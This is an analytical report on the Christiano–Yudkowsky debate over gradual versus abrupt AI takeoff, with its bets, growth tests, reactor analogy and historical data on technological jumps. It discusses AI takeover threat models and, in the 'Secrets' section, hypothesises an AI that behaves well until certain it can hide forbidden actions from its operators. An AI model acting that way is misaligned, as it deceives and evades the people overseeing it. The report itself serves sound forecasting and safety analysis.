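# Smooth Trends or Sudden Jumps: What AI Progress Since 2022 Says About Takeoff Views

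## The dispute and where it came from

In writing about AI risk, *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. People who expect AI to become dangerous disagree about what that period and the years just before it will look like. The gradualist view is that AI's capability and impact will rise through many intermediate steps, and that AI will create very large economic value before any system could take over. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has done the most to develop this view. The abrupt view is that a system past some threshold can be vastly more capable or consequential than its predecessors, and that there may be little warning in the economy beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has defended this view since the 2000s.

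The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the practical stakes roughly as follows. If takeoff is gradual, people will notice that something enormous is under way before it becomes catastrophic, and researchers can learn from testing weaker systems. Many companies and governments will be involved, so nobody will have much control. If takeoff is abrupt, transformative AI may arrive while conventional opinion still puts it thirty years away. Safety methods will then have to be ready in advance, with no trial and error, and whoever owns the first such system will decide what happens next. The essay also argues that the slower the takeoff you expect, the more you should invest in steering governments and companies, and the less in getting every technical detail right beforehand.

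### From Hanson to Christiano

The argument goes back to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog with a few thousand readers. Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Each invention would build on earlier ones, and the world would change over some decades with no identifiable turning point. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when you start counting. He thought that once researchers had built human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own work on improving AI would quickly make it superintelligent, meaning far more intelligent than any human.

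Hanson's version of the gradualist case now looks less plausible, because he expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning has moved much faster than brain uploading. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), published on 24 February 2018, made a new case for gradualism. It contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group ("fast takeoff") with a continuous acceleration spread much more widely ("slow takeoff"). Christiano thought slow takeoff was more likely, essentially because he expected somebody to build a slightly worse version of a powerful AI first, and that version would already matter a great deal, but still gave fast takeoff about one chance in three.

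The word "slow" has confused people ever since. Christiano argued that the two camps mostly agree about what happens once superintelligence exists and disagree about what comes before it. In a slow takeoff, weaker systems have already transformed the world before superintelligence arrives, so AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner".

Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He pointed out that people who believe in slow takeoff usually also expect the large impacts to come later, counting from today. Both claims can be true. If superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, the years before it are stranger under a slow takeoff. But in 2021, people who expected a slow takeoff also tended to expect a longer wait for the large impacts.

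### The four-year doubling test

Christiano also tried to make the disagreement measurable. By his criterion, takeoff is slow if world output, the total value of goods and services the world produces, doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This report calls that criterion the four-year doubling test.

For world output to double in four years, it must grow by an average of about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2). During a conversation in 2021, Christiano looked up the normal rate and found that it had been 3–4% a year since 2010. At that rate, output grows by 13–17% in four years and takes roughly two decades to double. A "slow" takeoff therefore requires growth to average about five times the normal rate for four years, though it could vary from year to year. For example, growth of 10%, 15%, 22% and 30% in successive years would also double output.

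The word "complete" is essential. Suppose output grows by 4% a year for three years and then doubles in the fourth. Output has more than doubled over the four years, but only because of the last one, so the test counts this as a fast takeoff. Without that word, no takeoff could count as fast, because output also doubles over any four years of growth that include a one-year doubling.

Christiano also stated a version in which an eight-year doubling comes before the first two-year doubling. An eight-year doubling requires growth of only about 9% a year, so this version could be settled earlier.

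Yudkowsky took the other side but disputed Christiano's description of it. Christiano had described the rival view as growth leaping from 3% a year to 3000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky instead expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead", with no measurable economic boom first. But if an AI transforming the solar system over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling, he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it.

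This definition is clear, but it is hard to use to find out who is right. It depends on which of two events comes first, and if Yudkowsky is correct, nobody will be alive to check. Ordinary growth on its own isn't evidence against Christiano, since both views allow for it while AI is still weak. It becomes evidence for Yudkowsky only to the extent that other measures suggest AI is getting close to dangerous.

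Christiano and Yudkowsky did find a milder marker, a single year of 10% world growth before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve. Yudkowsky said that if the growth clearly came from AI, rather than something like a rebound after a pandemic, it would look much more like Christiano's story coming true.

### Looking for something to bet on

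That exchange comes from a series of chatroom conversations in the autumn of 2021. On 14 September Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then argued live. Ajeya Cotra, who had written a well-known forecast of AI timelines, joined on 20 September, and the discussions continued in stages until late November. MIRI (2021) published the transcript of the first exchange on 22 November.

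MIRI summarizes the two positions in its index to the series. Christiano thought people essentially already had the technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) in systems like OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They needed only to scale it up over the coming decades, and its impact would grow gradually and predictably. Yudkowsky thought nobody yet knew how to build AGI or how far off it was. He expected that when somebody worked it out, AGI would probably come as a surprise and progress very quickly to the point where it could save or destroy the world.

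Each also thought recent history supported his view. Christiano told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky's views, so far as they predicted anything about 2015–2020, had been much more wrong than right. Yudkowsky had the impression that those years had departed even further from Hanson's picture than he himself had. The natural way to resolve such a disagreement is to write down predictions in advance, and Christiano kept offering to bet on practically anything. Most of the attempts failed, for reasons that also limit how much any evidence since 2022 can show.

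Money was one candidate. Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had just come out, and Christiano guessed that its value would climb quickly to some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky declined to offer a rival curve: five years of stagnation would not be very surprising, and neither would a massive leap within two. Yudkowsky also worried that earnings are a poor proxy for usefulness, since competition can hold down what sellers earn while buyers gain a lot. (Anyone following this argument today will mostly meet *annualized revenue*, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $50 million in June has annualized revenue of $600 million, even if it earned far less than that over the previous twelve months. It measures current pace, and for a fast-growing company it runs well ahead of the last year's accounts.)

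Test scores were another. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with an agreed way of marking the answers, used to compare AI systems. Cotra suggested taking a set of such measures and betting on how many would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but predicted that, in negotiating the bet, he would point to some trend that seemed to favour abruptness, such as a shrinking gap between matching humans at a task and far surpassing them, and Christiano would call it a fine trend and bet on its continuing. Each thought his own theory was the one that fitted ordinary reality, so both would forecast the next year by extending the same trends.

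This stemmed from a disagreement about the economy. Yudkowsky expects regulation, slow adoption and the limits of organisations (*deployment friction*, for short) to keep even impressive AI from changing output much. Christiano's main update from the first night was that Yudkowsky therefore did not predict that any developer would suddenly make a fortune, even one that could suddenly end the world. That ruled out most of the easy bets, since "worth a lot of money" had been the only general standard they could agree on for what counted as a big deal. Yudkowsky later summarised the problem in a comment under the published transcript, writing that "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply" and smooth growth that ends the world smoothly would look alike for the next few years. They eventually agreed on one bet, about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

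Even a successful set of bets would have moved a neutral observer only modestly. The *likelihood ratio* measures how much more probable one view made an observation than the other did. Christiano once imagined five questions, with Yudkowsky giving a 20% chance that something crazy happens on each and Christiano giving 5%. If the questions are independent and nothing crazy happens on any of them, Christiano would have given that result a probability of 0.95⁵, about 77%, and Yudkowsky 0.8⁵, about 33%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.4 to 1 in Christiano's favour, so someone who started at 50–50 between them should move to about 70–30.

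People often express the ratio as its base-2 logarithm, in *bits* of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. Here the evidence favors Christiano by 1.2 bits. But if exactly one of the five surprises happens, the ratio favors Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1, or one bit. Real surprises in AI are also not independent, since a single new method can produce several at once. A run of surprises is therefore weaker evidence than the multiplication implies.

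### How soon, how abrupt, how hard

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from mixing up how abrupt takeoff will be with when powerful AI will arrive and how hard it will be to make that AI reliably pursue what its developers intend (alignment).

Views about takeoff are separate from views about timelines, the field's term for when powerful AI will arrive. A slow takeoff is a gradual one, and it could begin soon. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs a case, which it attributes to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that powerful AI arriving soon and developing gradually would be the safest combination. Its two writers don't fully accept the argument, but the combination is coherent. Someone can also believe in an abrupt takeoff without believing it will come early. Yudkowsky's position in 2021, for example, was that the date was hard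 to know.

A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, distinguishes the speed of a takeoff from its continuity, which is whether capabilities improve smoothly or in unexpected jumps. A very fast takeoff can still be continuous. In the 2021 conversations, for example, Christiano described AI making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then perhaps doubling its speed again after six months, and again after three more. This progress would be continuous because each step has a precursor, even though the last two doublings would take only nine months.

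Christiano repeated the point in June 2022, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He argued that most thinkers badly overestimate how long AI will take to go from having a large impact on the world to transforming it unrecognizably. He expected this to take years rather than decades, with a real chance of months. He also doubted that people would strongly agree about the danger, even in a gradual takeoff, until AI systems already posed a meaningful risk of catastrophe each year.

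Christiano, the gradualist, is less worried about alignment than Yudkowsky, but he opens the same 2022 post by agreeing that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, possibly in something like a sudden coup. He said we mostly don't know how hard alignment is. In 2023 Fortune reported an interview in which he, by then a former head of language model alignment at OpenAI, put the chance of doom at up to 50–50 shortly after AI systems reach human level.

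"Doom" covers several outcomes in that estimate. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* gives more detailed figures: 22% for AI takeover, 9% for most people dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for humanity ruining its prospects some other way during a period of very rapid change. Together these make a 46% chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

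In the 2021 conversations, Christiano said the danger from misalignment was nearly independent of takeoff speed, except that a fast takeoff makes advance preparation more valuable. That exception is a large part of the dispute. Christiano accepts Yudkowsky's claim that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try, when a system could really take over. But he rejects the further claim that earlier experiments and failures can't teach us much about how to do it. The number of those experiments and failures depends on how many intermediate systems there are and how long they are around.

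## What each view says we should see before dangerous AI

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how much difference a small improvement in AI methods can make. Most of their predictions about the years before dangerous AI follow from this disagreement, including how many weaker systems will come first. In his commentary on Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky described a chain from technology to cognition to impact, in which better methods produce a more capable AI and the more capable AI changes the world. Christiano expects a modest improvement in methods to cause a fairly modest change in the world. Yudkowsky thinks either link in the chain can turn a modest improvement into an enormous one.

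### Why gradualists expect steady progress

Christiano's case starts with economics. When many people spend heavily on improving something, they soon use up the easy improvements. The remaining ones are mostly small, and different groups find them at different times, so overall progress is fairly steady. In a neglected field, one well-funded team can leap ahead of everyone else. Christiano gives DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an example, since individual programmers had written the best earlier Go programs.

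A commenter on the 2021 conversations stated the prediction more carefully, saying that the more effort people put into improving a metric, the more reliably its trend line stays straight, as long as the trend in effort stays straight too. A metric that nobody is working on can jump at any time. In Cotra's example of early aviation, a gradualist would predict the cost per mile of travel, which many people were trying to lower, but not how high anyone had flown. If spending on a problem suddenly multiplies, the results can also jump.

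Gradualists also need to predict that people will work hard on making AI capable, and on using it to automate AI research, before any system could take over. That prediction rests on different evidence, such as what AI companies are already trying to do. The essay *continuous takeoff is a bad name* argues that sorting people into believers in "continuous" and "discontinuous" progress obscures what they think. The objection is reasonable, since nobody in this debate expects every trend line to stay straight.

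In the same discussion, the gradualist side accepted that you should predict a jump when you know about a critical threshold, as with nuclear weapons or reaching orbit. Christiano and Yudkowsky's biggest disagreement may be over whether AI has such a threshold. Even when there is a threshold, the size of the jump depends on what you measure. The Soviet R-7 rocket, which put Sputnik into orbit, had a far longer range than the German V-2 of about fifteen years earlier, but only about twice the range of a Second World War bomber.

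In 2021, Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever new idea helped more than using four times as much computing power (*compute*), and that it took a smaller jump to surprise him as the field grew. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. Christiano checked the original paper and found a gain worth roughly 100 times the compute on English–German translation and 10 times on English–French. He counted this against his view but still forecast that such gains would become smaller and rarer. He said that if teams of 10 or 20 people were still getting hundredfold speedups as transformative AI approached, the world would look nothing like the one he expected.

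His argument also depends on which systems get built first. Suppose a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, he argues, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could merely transform the world, and collecting six months of enormous profits. Likewise, if a system could improve itself to a decisive level in a day, then years earlier there was probably a system that could have done so in a month, and it would have reached that level first. On this view, developers start selling each kind of AI when it is barely useful, and its value rises from there.

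On Christiano's view, AI will be a gigantic industry by the time it is close to dangerous. In 2021 he guessed that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and he imagined trillions by then. He pictured Google and its peers growing to 10–20% of the US economy; Google alone was about 1% at the time. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in its entire history to spending $1 trillion in a single year.

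A fair objection is that these predictions depend on where you draw the boundary of a "field". Small startups often beat large companies at things the large companies had every reason to want, and a whole investment industry profits from this. A gradualist can always say afterwards that the startup had found an area with little competition. Almost any surprise can be explained this way in hindsight, so it matters that Christiano was willing to commit himself in advance.

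### Overtaking human researchers

The economic argument leaves out AI's special ability to help improve itself. Gradualists think this will speed up progress enormously, but they expect the acceleration to start slowly.

A simple model shows why. Let *A* stand for the quality of AI, *h* for the constant rate at which people improve it, and *r* for how strongly AI contributes to its own improvement. Then:

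rate of progress = *h* + *rA*

At first *A* is close to zero and people do nearly all the work. At some point *rA* grows to equal *h*, so AI is contributing as much as people are. That sounds like a momentous day, but the rate of progress has only doubled since the start. If we set *h* to 1 and choose *r* so that the total rate doubles every two years, the model gives:

| Years from start | Human contribution | AI contribution | Total rate |
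|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

By year six AI is doing seven-eighths of the work, and nothing abrupt has happened.

Christiano expects steeper growth. He thought human researchers alone would double the efficiency of AI about once a year. Once AI did most of the work, he expected doublings to take about six months, and later ones to come faster still. If each doubling took half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into a single year, though obviously some limit would stop this first. Even this explosion would start slowly, because the one-year doublings come before the six-month ones.

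*davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a similar ramp in researcher Tom Davidson's work. AI like Codex speeds up research a little, AI that can help choose good settings for experiments speeds it up more, and AI close to human level does the vast majority of the work. The early stages take slightly less time than you would naively expect, and the late ones take much less. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, even modest early automation produces a lot of acceleration in Davidson's model, provided AI eventually automates most of the intellectual work in research.

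Christiano also argued to Yudkowsky that AI will overtake people as the main source of progress when it is about as fast as they are. If people take a year to double AI's capability, an AI that takes eleven months would overtake them before any AI could do it in ten seconds. He thinks human culture likewise overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast. Yudkowsky doubted that this moment could be located in human prehistory, or that anyone could measure "real actual AI progress" as a single quantity. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the compute needed for a fixed task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to know but not obviously relevant to anything important.

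The argument assumes that people use AI for research as soon as it helps, and Christiano accepts that he could be wrong if they don't. He thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI in AI research, or can't for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day start using it. In the model above, progress also jumps if people work without AI for six years and then start using it, with the rate going from 1 to about 3 overnight. Deployment friction could therefore make progress inside a research lab more abrupt, although people in this debate usually cite it as a reason to expect gradual change in the economy.

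A subtler problem is that research consists of many different tasks, and AI won't learn all of them at once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, how much research it gets out of a given amount of compute on those tasks. The usual economic model combines the two, which implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Making AI more efficient without making it more capable is like adding students. It helps for a while, but then the tasks that AI can't do limit progress.

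In the strictest case, tasks have to happen one after another, and AI does its share instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. If AI takes over 90% of the work, research becomes 10 times faster. At 99% it becomes 100 times faster, and at 100% there is no limit. So bottlenecks keep the early acceleration small, but removing the last few can suddenly make research much faster. Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that by the time people leave a process completely, they will only have been improving its output modestly, so their departure won't matter much. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses, or how people stopped being useful in Go. The strict case exaggerates the effect, since researchers can rearrange their work around a bottleneck, but the bottleneck objection still seems to me the most serious one to the gentle crossover, and it doesn't depend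 on a mysterious insight.

### A core of intelligence

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the human brain. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10% of the impact on their surroundings. Natural selection favoured ancestors who could chip handaxes and outwit one another, yet the resulting brains were general enough to build nuclear power plants, which no ancestor had ever needed to do. He concludes that there is a core of general intelligence, and a fairly small change in design can unlock many abilities together. If AI developers find something similar, the previous system might be built on 19 of the 20 critical insights but be much less than 95% as intelligent and have very little of the impact.

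Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness. Qualities not under selection can change quickly once something else changes, whereas AI developers are trying to build useful systems at every stage. If generality helps, they will spend more or sacrifice speed to get it early, so the first general AI will be weak.

Yudkowsky accepts that AI may develop differently from brains, but he objects to treating smooth progress as the default once someone has explained away the best example of a jump. His objection seems right. Christiano's reply weakens the evidence for an abrupt takeoff without adding any for a gradual one. Evidence for a gradual takeoff has to come from the record of crowded industries. Yudkowsky's example is also weak evidence on its own, because it shows that designs like the human brain are possible but gives little indication of what AI developers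 will build on the way to one.

Yudkowsky argued that weak versions of the kind of AI that leads to general intelligence might look unprofitable until very late, while investors put their money into better factory robots. He compared this to investing in the fastest animal. For nearly all of history, humans would have been a terrible investment, and an investor looking for ideas to copy would have studied falcons. Humans became faster than cheetahs only once they had enough general intelligence to build vehicles, and by then they had already surpassed other animals at nearly everything else.

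Christiano thought this compared the wrong things. He cared less about when a general AI becomes the best robot than about when it can replace some of the people who design robots or AI. He expected even a mediocre general AI to be hugely valuable for that. Yudkowsky replied that when AI can replace people at designing better robots, the world is about to end or already has. So they disagree about how much useful research an AI can do before it is dangerous, and we can at least observe this.

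The researcher Carl Shulman, who in 2021 was more pessimistic than Christiano about the outcome, raised a different objection. He argued that growing feedback between AI and AI research already produces wildly accelerating progress. Anyone who also expects a giant algorithmic leap, with no cruder version beforehand, is adding a second rare event at the same time and should assign the combination a lower probability. Yudkowsky can answer that these aren't separate events, because on his account finding the core of intelligence may be what sets off the feedback. That answer works only if such a core exists.

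#### Secrets

Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's picture also needs a world without secrets, which the investor Peter Thiel defines as important things that could be known but that hardly anyone knows. In such a world, nobody could spend $1 billion on the crucial approach to AI before somebody else had spent $100 million on it, because everyone would already have noticed how promising it was. Yudkowsky says technologies often come from outside the areas that attract most of the money. Most of the money going into transport had little to do with the Wright brothers' aeroplane, and the first atomic pile was a tiny part of military research.

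But in 2021 he also said he could imagine the first path to lethal AI attracting heavy investment, with dozens of companies racing to develop it, though this was less like the history of technology he knew. He expected "weird, discontinuous, and fatal behaviors" even in that case. Heavy investment in the approach that turns out to matter is therefore evidence that it wasn't a secret, but it doesn't affect his other reasons for expecting abruptness.

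One of those reasons is that an AI that wants something its operators would forbid might wait to act until it is certain they won't catch it. If it can hide 95% of what its actions mean, it has good reason to do nothing, since they might still catch it. Once it is certain it can hide everything, it has good reason to act. Even if its ability to deceive improved smoothly between those two points, people would see a long period of good behaviour followed by a catastrophe.

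### The reactor

Yudkowsky's most precise argument is an analogy with nuclear reactors. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of further splits each split causes. If *k* is 0.9, one split leads on average to 0.9 more, which lead to 0.81 more, and so on. The whole chain averages 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) splits, or 10 in this case.

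| Multiplication factor *k* | Total splits from one initial split |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| Above 1 | Grows without limit |

A smooth increase in *k* can completely change the total number of splits. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 8 splits. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 900, and raising it by a further 0.002 removes the limit on the total.

If each improvement makes an AI system a little better at AI research, it leads on average to *k* further improvements of the same size. The process dies out when *k* is below 1, unless people keep adding improvements, and continues by itself when *k* is above 1. Yudkowsky made the nuclear comparison in reply to Christiano's claim that a mediocre self-improver will come before a great one. He didn't deny this, but pointed out that although there was certainly an almost self-sustaining pile before the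 first self-sustaining reactor, at the University of Chicago, it came only about an hour before.

Yudkowsky objected that Christiano had slipped from saying a mediocre self-improving AI would come "before" a great one to saying it would come "years before". Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, which is a very short time for evolution. Yudkowsky thought the equivalent gap between the mediocre AI and the great one might be a month, or possibly an hour.

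The reactor model doesn't determine how long the warning period would be, because it leaves out how much *k* rises from one system to the next and how long each cycle takes. Suppose successive AI systems have *k* of 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. Each human improvement then leads to a total of 10, 20, 50 and 100 improvements, and everyone in the field would notice long before the threshold. But if *k* goes from 0.5 to 1.1 in one release, the last system before the explosion would only have doubled the value of human work.

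The speed of takeoff also depends on how long each cycle takes. Suppose *k* = 1.01, just over the threshold. If a cycle takes a month, because AI has to run experiments and train a new model, the pace of improvement rises by about 13% in a year. If a cycle takes an hour, it rises more than fivefold in a week. Crossing the threshold is a change in kind in both cases, but only the second resembles the abrupt takeoff Yudkowsky describes. An abrupt takeoff needs big steps or short cycles, and the reactor analogy alone gives no reason to expect either. But gradualists can't rule them out just because a weaker system comes first.

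*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence on whether AI research could sustain itself in this way. Diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent it, though the data are limited and the models stylized, but a shortage of compute might. If the experiments behind new ideas need proportionally more compute as the largest models grow, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion. Nobody is sure whether experiments do need more. The paper concludes that a coherent path to an explosion exists, and that AI research hasn't yet crossed the threshold but is probably approaching it.

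People who expect a rapid takeoff today tend to rely on this feedback more than on a secret insight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes their view as one where AI compresses years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside AI laboratories and before much economic deployment. This view combines Christiano's mechanism with a conclusion about warning that is close to Yudkowsky's. Researchers inside the lab might see smooth but steep progress while everyone else sees very little. The survey also describes a third position, that fundamental constraints will limit the pace no matter how much research AI does.

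### What Yudkowsky didn't predict

Yudkowsky's view is compatible with some smooth graphs, so not every smooth graph is evidence for Christiano's. The debate is often simplified to Christiano predicting smooth graphs and Yudkowsky predicting jumpy ones.

Yudkowsky predicted smoother growth in world output than Christiano did, because he expected friction to slow the deployment of AI. His favourite example was vaccines. Designing one might take a day, but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes almost nothing. He suggested that the company that ends the world might also be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but that the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car. Christiano replied that AI would pass through an intermediate stage between being slow to deploy and being fast to deploy.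 He also thought it improbable that every country would refuse to let AI build factories, robots and solar panels.

For AI, he too would extend current trends in the near term, but he thought that trends in any one technology often break down, and that new algorithms as important as the transformer would sometimes push the overall trend upward. He expected that benchmarks people can game would often stay on trend even as they stopped measuring what they were meant to measure. He also allowed for slow periods, and had a rough feeling that AI had progressed faster from 2015 to 2017 than from 2018 to 2020. A very long plateau at a high level would fit his view poorly, though, because somebody would eventually put such capable AI to work.

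Yudkowsky also thought AI could become a big business before it became dangerous. Asked what he might see in ten years without dangerous AI, he listed self-driving cars, a much better Codex, and AI companions as a hundred-billion-dollar industry, and said such a world would surprise him only mildly. A company earning tens of billions of dollars from AI therefore doesn't by itself refute his view, especially if it sells something lightly regulated, such as software.

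Christiano found this frustrating, with some reason. A forecaster who allows for everything does worse when progress is steady than one who expected it to be. Suppose Christiano gives an 80% chance that a product will improve steadily, while Yudkowsky gives 60% because he leaves more room for stagnation or a leap. If the product improves steadily, the likelihood ratio is 1.33 to 1 in Christiano's favour, or about 0.4 bits. That's very little evidence, but it accumulates every time something boring happens.

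During the conversations, Yudkowsky said that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play, would flatly falsify Christiano's view if the result was true. By one outside estimate, it needed about a quarter as much play as its predecessor. Christiano guessed that the field had made a fourfold gain and then a twofold gain in the preceding years, so another fourfold gain was hardly a break from the trend. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary and conceded a point, though neither thought the point was very important or that the true size of the gain was settled.

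He complained in turn that whenever he named a surprising event, Christiano could say the field was too small or too poorly funded for his view to apply. This is a weakness in the gradualist view as a guide to the early 2020s. Its strongest predictions are about an enormous, crowded industry, so they become easier to test as investment grows. A clever trick that made leading language models ten times more efficient would be much stronger evidence against Christiano's view in 2026 than it would have been in 2021.

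Both men named developments that would shift their views. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky if AI could fully replace human programmers while investment in improving it was still small, or if AI could run a factory that builds factories while still having little effect on the economy. He would also move if making models bigger stopped working and one clever idea then made something crazy happen. Yudkowsky said that spending more than $50 billion on a single model would feel a little more like Christiano's world, and that spending $10 trillion, or paying ordinary good programmers $20 million a year, would feel much more like it.

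Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed whether AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, before the world economy sustained growth of 7% a year. Christiano put the chance at about one in three. Yudkowsky thought it was more likely, mostly because he doubted that such growth would come at all. A proof coming first would therefore favour Yudkowsky's view, but only slightly. Christiano said it wouldn't surprise him much, because he expected 7% growth to come fairly late in AI's development.

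The table shows what each view implies for the main kinds of evidence. "Permits" means that an observation fits the view, but the view gives no particular reason to expect it.

| Observable | Gradualist view | Abrupt view | Where they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark curves | Predicts steady gains on measures that many people work to improve. Finds it surprising if single ideas keep beating a fourfold increase in compute. | Permits steady gains, lulls and jumps. Finds none of these very surprising on any one graph. | Most near-term trends continue, and neglected measures can jump. |
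| Product revenue | Predicts weak early products whose value climbs steadily. Finds it surprising if a product goes from nothing to $100 billion a year. | Permits stagnation, steady growth or a leap, especially where regulation is light. Finds trillions from improvements across the whole economy surprising. | AI can earn a lot of money before it is dangerous. |
| Investment | Predicts early and rapid growth, eventually to trillions of dollars a year. Finds it surprising if investment stays small when AI can replace programmers. | Permits a gold rush, and permits a decisive system from a small project outside it. Finds trillions a year surprising. | Rising investment alone, at the levels of the early 2020s, separates the views only weakly. |
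| World output | Predicts that takeoff will pass the four-year doubling test. Finds ordinary growth right up to a takeover surprising. | Predicts growth near its old trend until the end. Finds a year of 10% growth clearly caused by AI surprising. | Growth stays ordinary while AI is weak. |
| AI-assisted research | Predicts that AI will substantially speed up the whole field well before it can take over. Finds a leap from negligible help to full automation surprising. | Permits growing assistance. Predicts very rapid progress soon after some threshold, perhaps with only days or weeks of mediocre self-improvement first. | AI helps with research before it can do all of it, and the feedback can eventually become extremely fast. |

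## How to tell a smooth trend from a jump

These predictions are hard to check against the record because the same series of AI systems can appear as a straight line on one graph and a sudden jump on another. Someone who already favours one view can usually find a graph that supports it.

### Measuring a jump in years

A *jump* is a one-off gain well above what the earlier trend predicted. You can compare jumps across technologies by stating them as years of earlier progress gained at once:

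size of jump = (gain ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last record

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of past technologies by the research group AI Impacts, measures a jump in years of progress at the old rate. In its example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years.

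A *trend break* is a lasting change in the rate of progress, and it can happen without a jump. Around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, growth in the land speed record went from 1.8 mph a year to 164 mph a year. But no single car was more than ten years ahead of a straight line through all the records.

The size of a jump depends heavily on how you extend the earlier trend. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. If you expect ships to grow exponentially, it came about 400 years early. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than exponentially, on a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years early.

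AI Impacts counted only jumps worth more than ten years of progress, and called those of a century or more "large". These thresholds are too high for AI. Christiano guessed that people make AI about twice as efficient every year, and at that rate a ten-year jump would be a thousandfold gain at once. Even the transformer's hundredfold gain on English–German translation would be worth less than seven years. In a comment on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which makes its own estimate of how common jumps are, one reader imagined a secret American project costing $1 trillion when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. That project would have put spending slightly less than four years ahead of trend. So even a two-year jump in AI would be a big event, and the absence of ten-year jumps is only weak evidence that progress is smooth.

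### How often technologies jump

To find candidates, AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, many of them from the public. The group then studied 38 trends in about 21 areas. Ten events put at least one trend clearly more than a century ahead:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the Great Eastern
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
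- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a high-temperature superconductor

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one such jump. Each trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any given year, but these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress.

The researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump, so 32% is too high for technology in general, and they call it a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Its author judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had a "big" one. Assuming that a third of these would survive closer study leaves 4 in 50, which the essay rounds to 10%. This sample is less biased, but the jumps were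 measured less carefully, since the author relied mostly on encyclopedia articles and personal judgment. The essay raises the figure to 30% for AI, though its author admits to having no principled method for doing so.

I think this suggests that large jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare. Neither figure is the probability of an abrupt takeoff, because a jump on some measure may hardly matter. The Great Eastern, for example, was much larger than any earlier ship, but it lost money for years and never filled its holds.

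*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also gives some hints about where jumps occur. Counting smaller and less certain cases, trends in product features, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while other trends averaged 0.7. Features that weren't the main point of the activity also jumped more than measures of overall performance. This fits Christiano's view that measures jump when few people are trying to improve them, but Grace lists the effect of effort as a question for future work. Nuclear weapons are an awkward case for his view because they came out of an enormous project and were still about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per weight. However, it isn't clear that they were a cheaper way of causing explosions.

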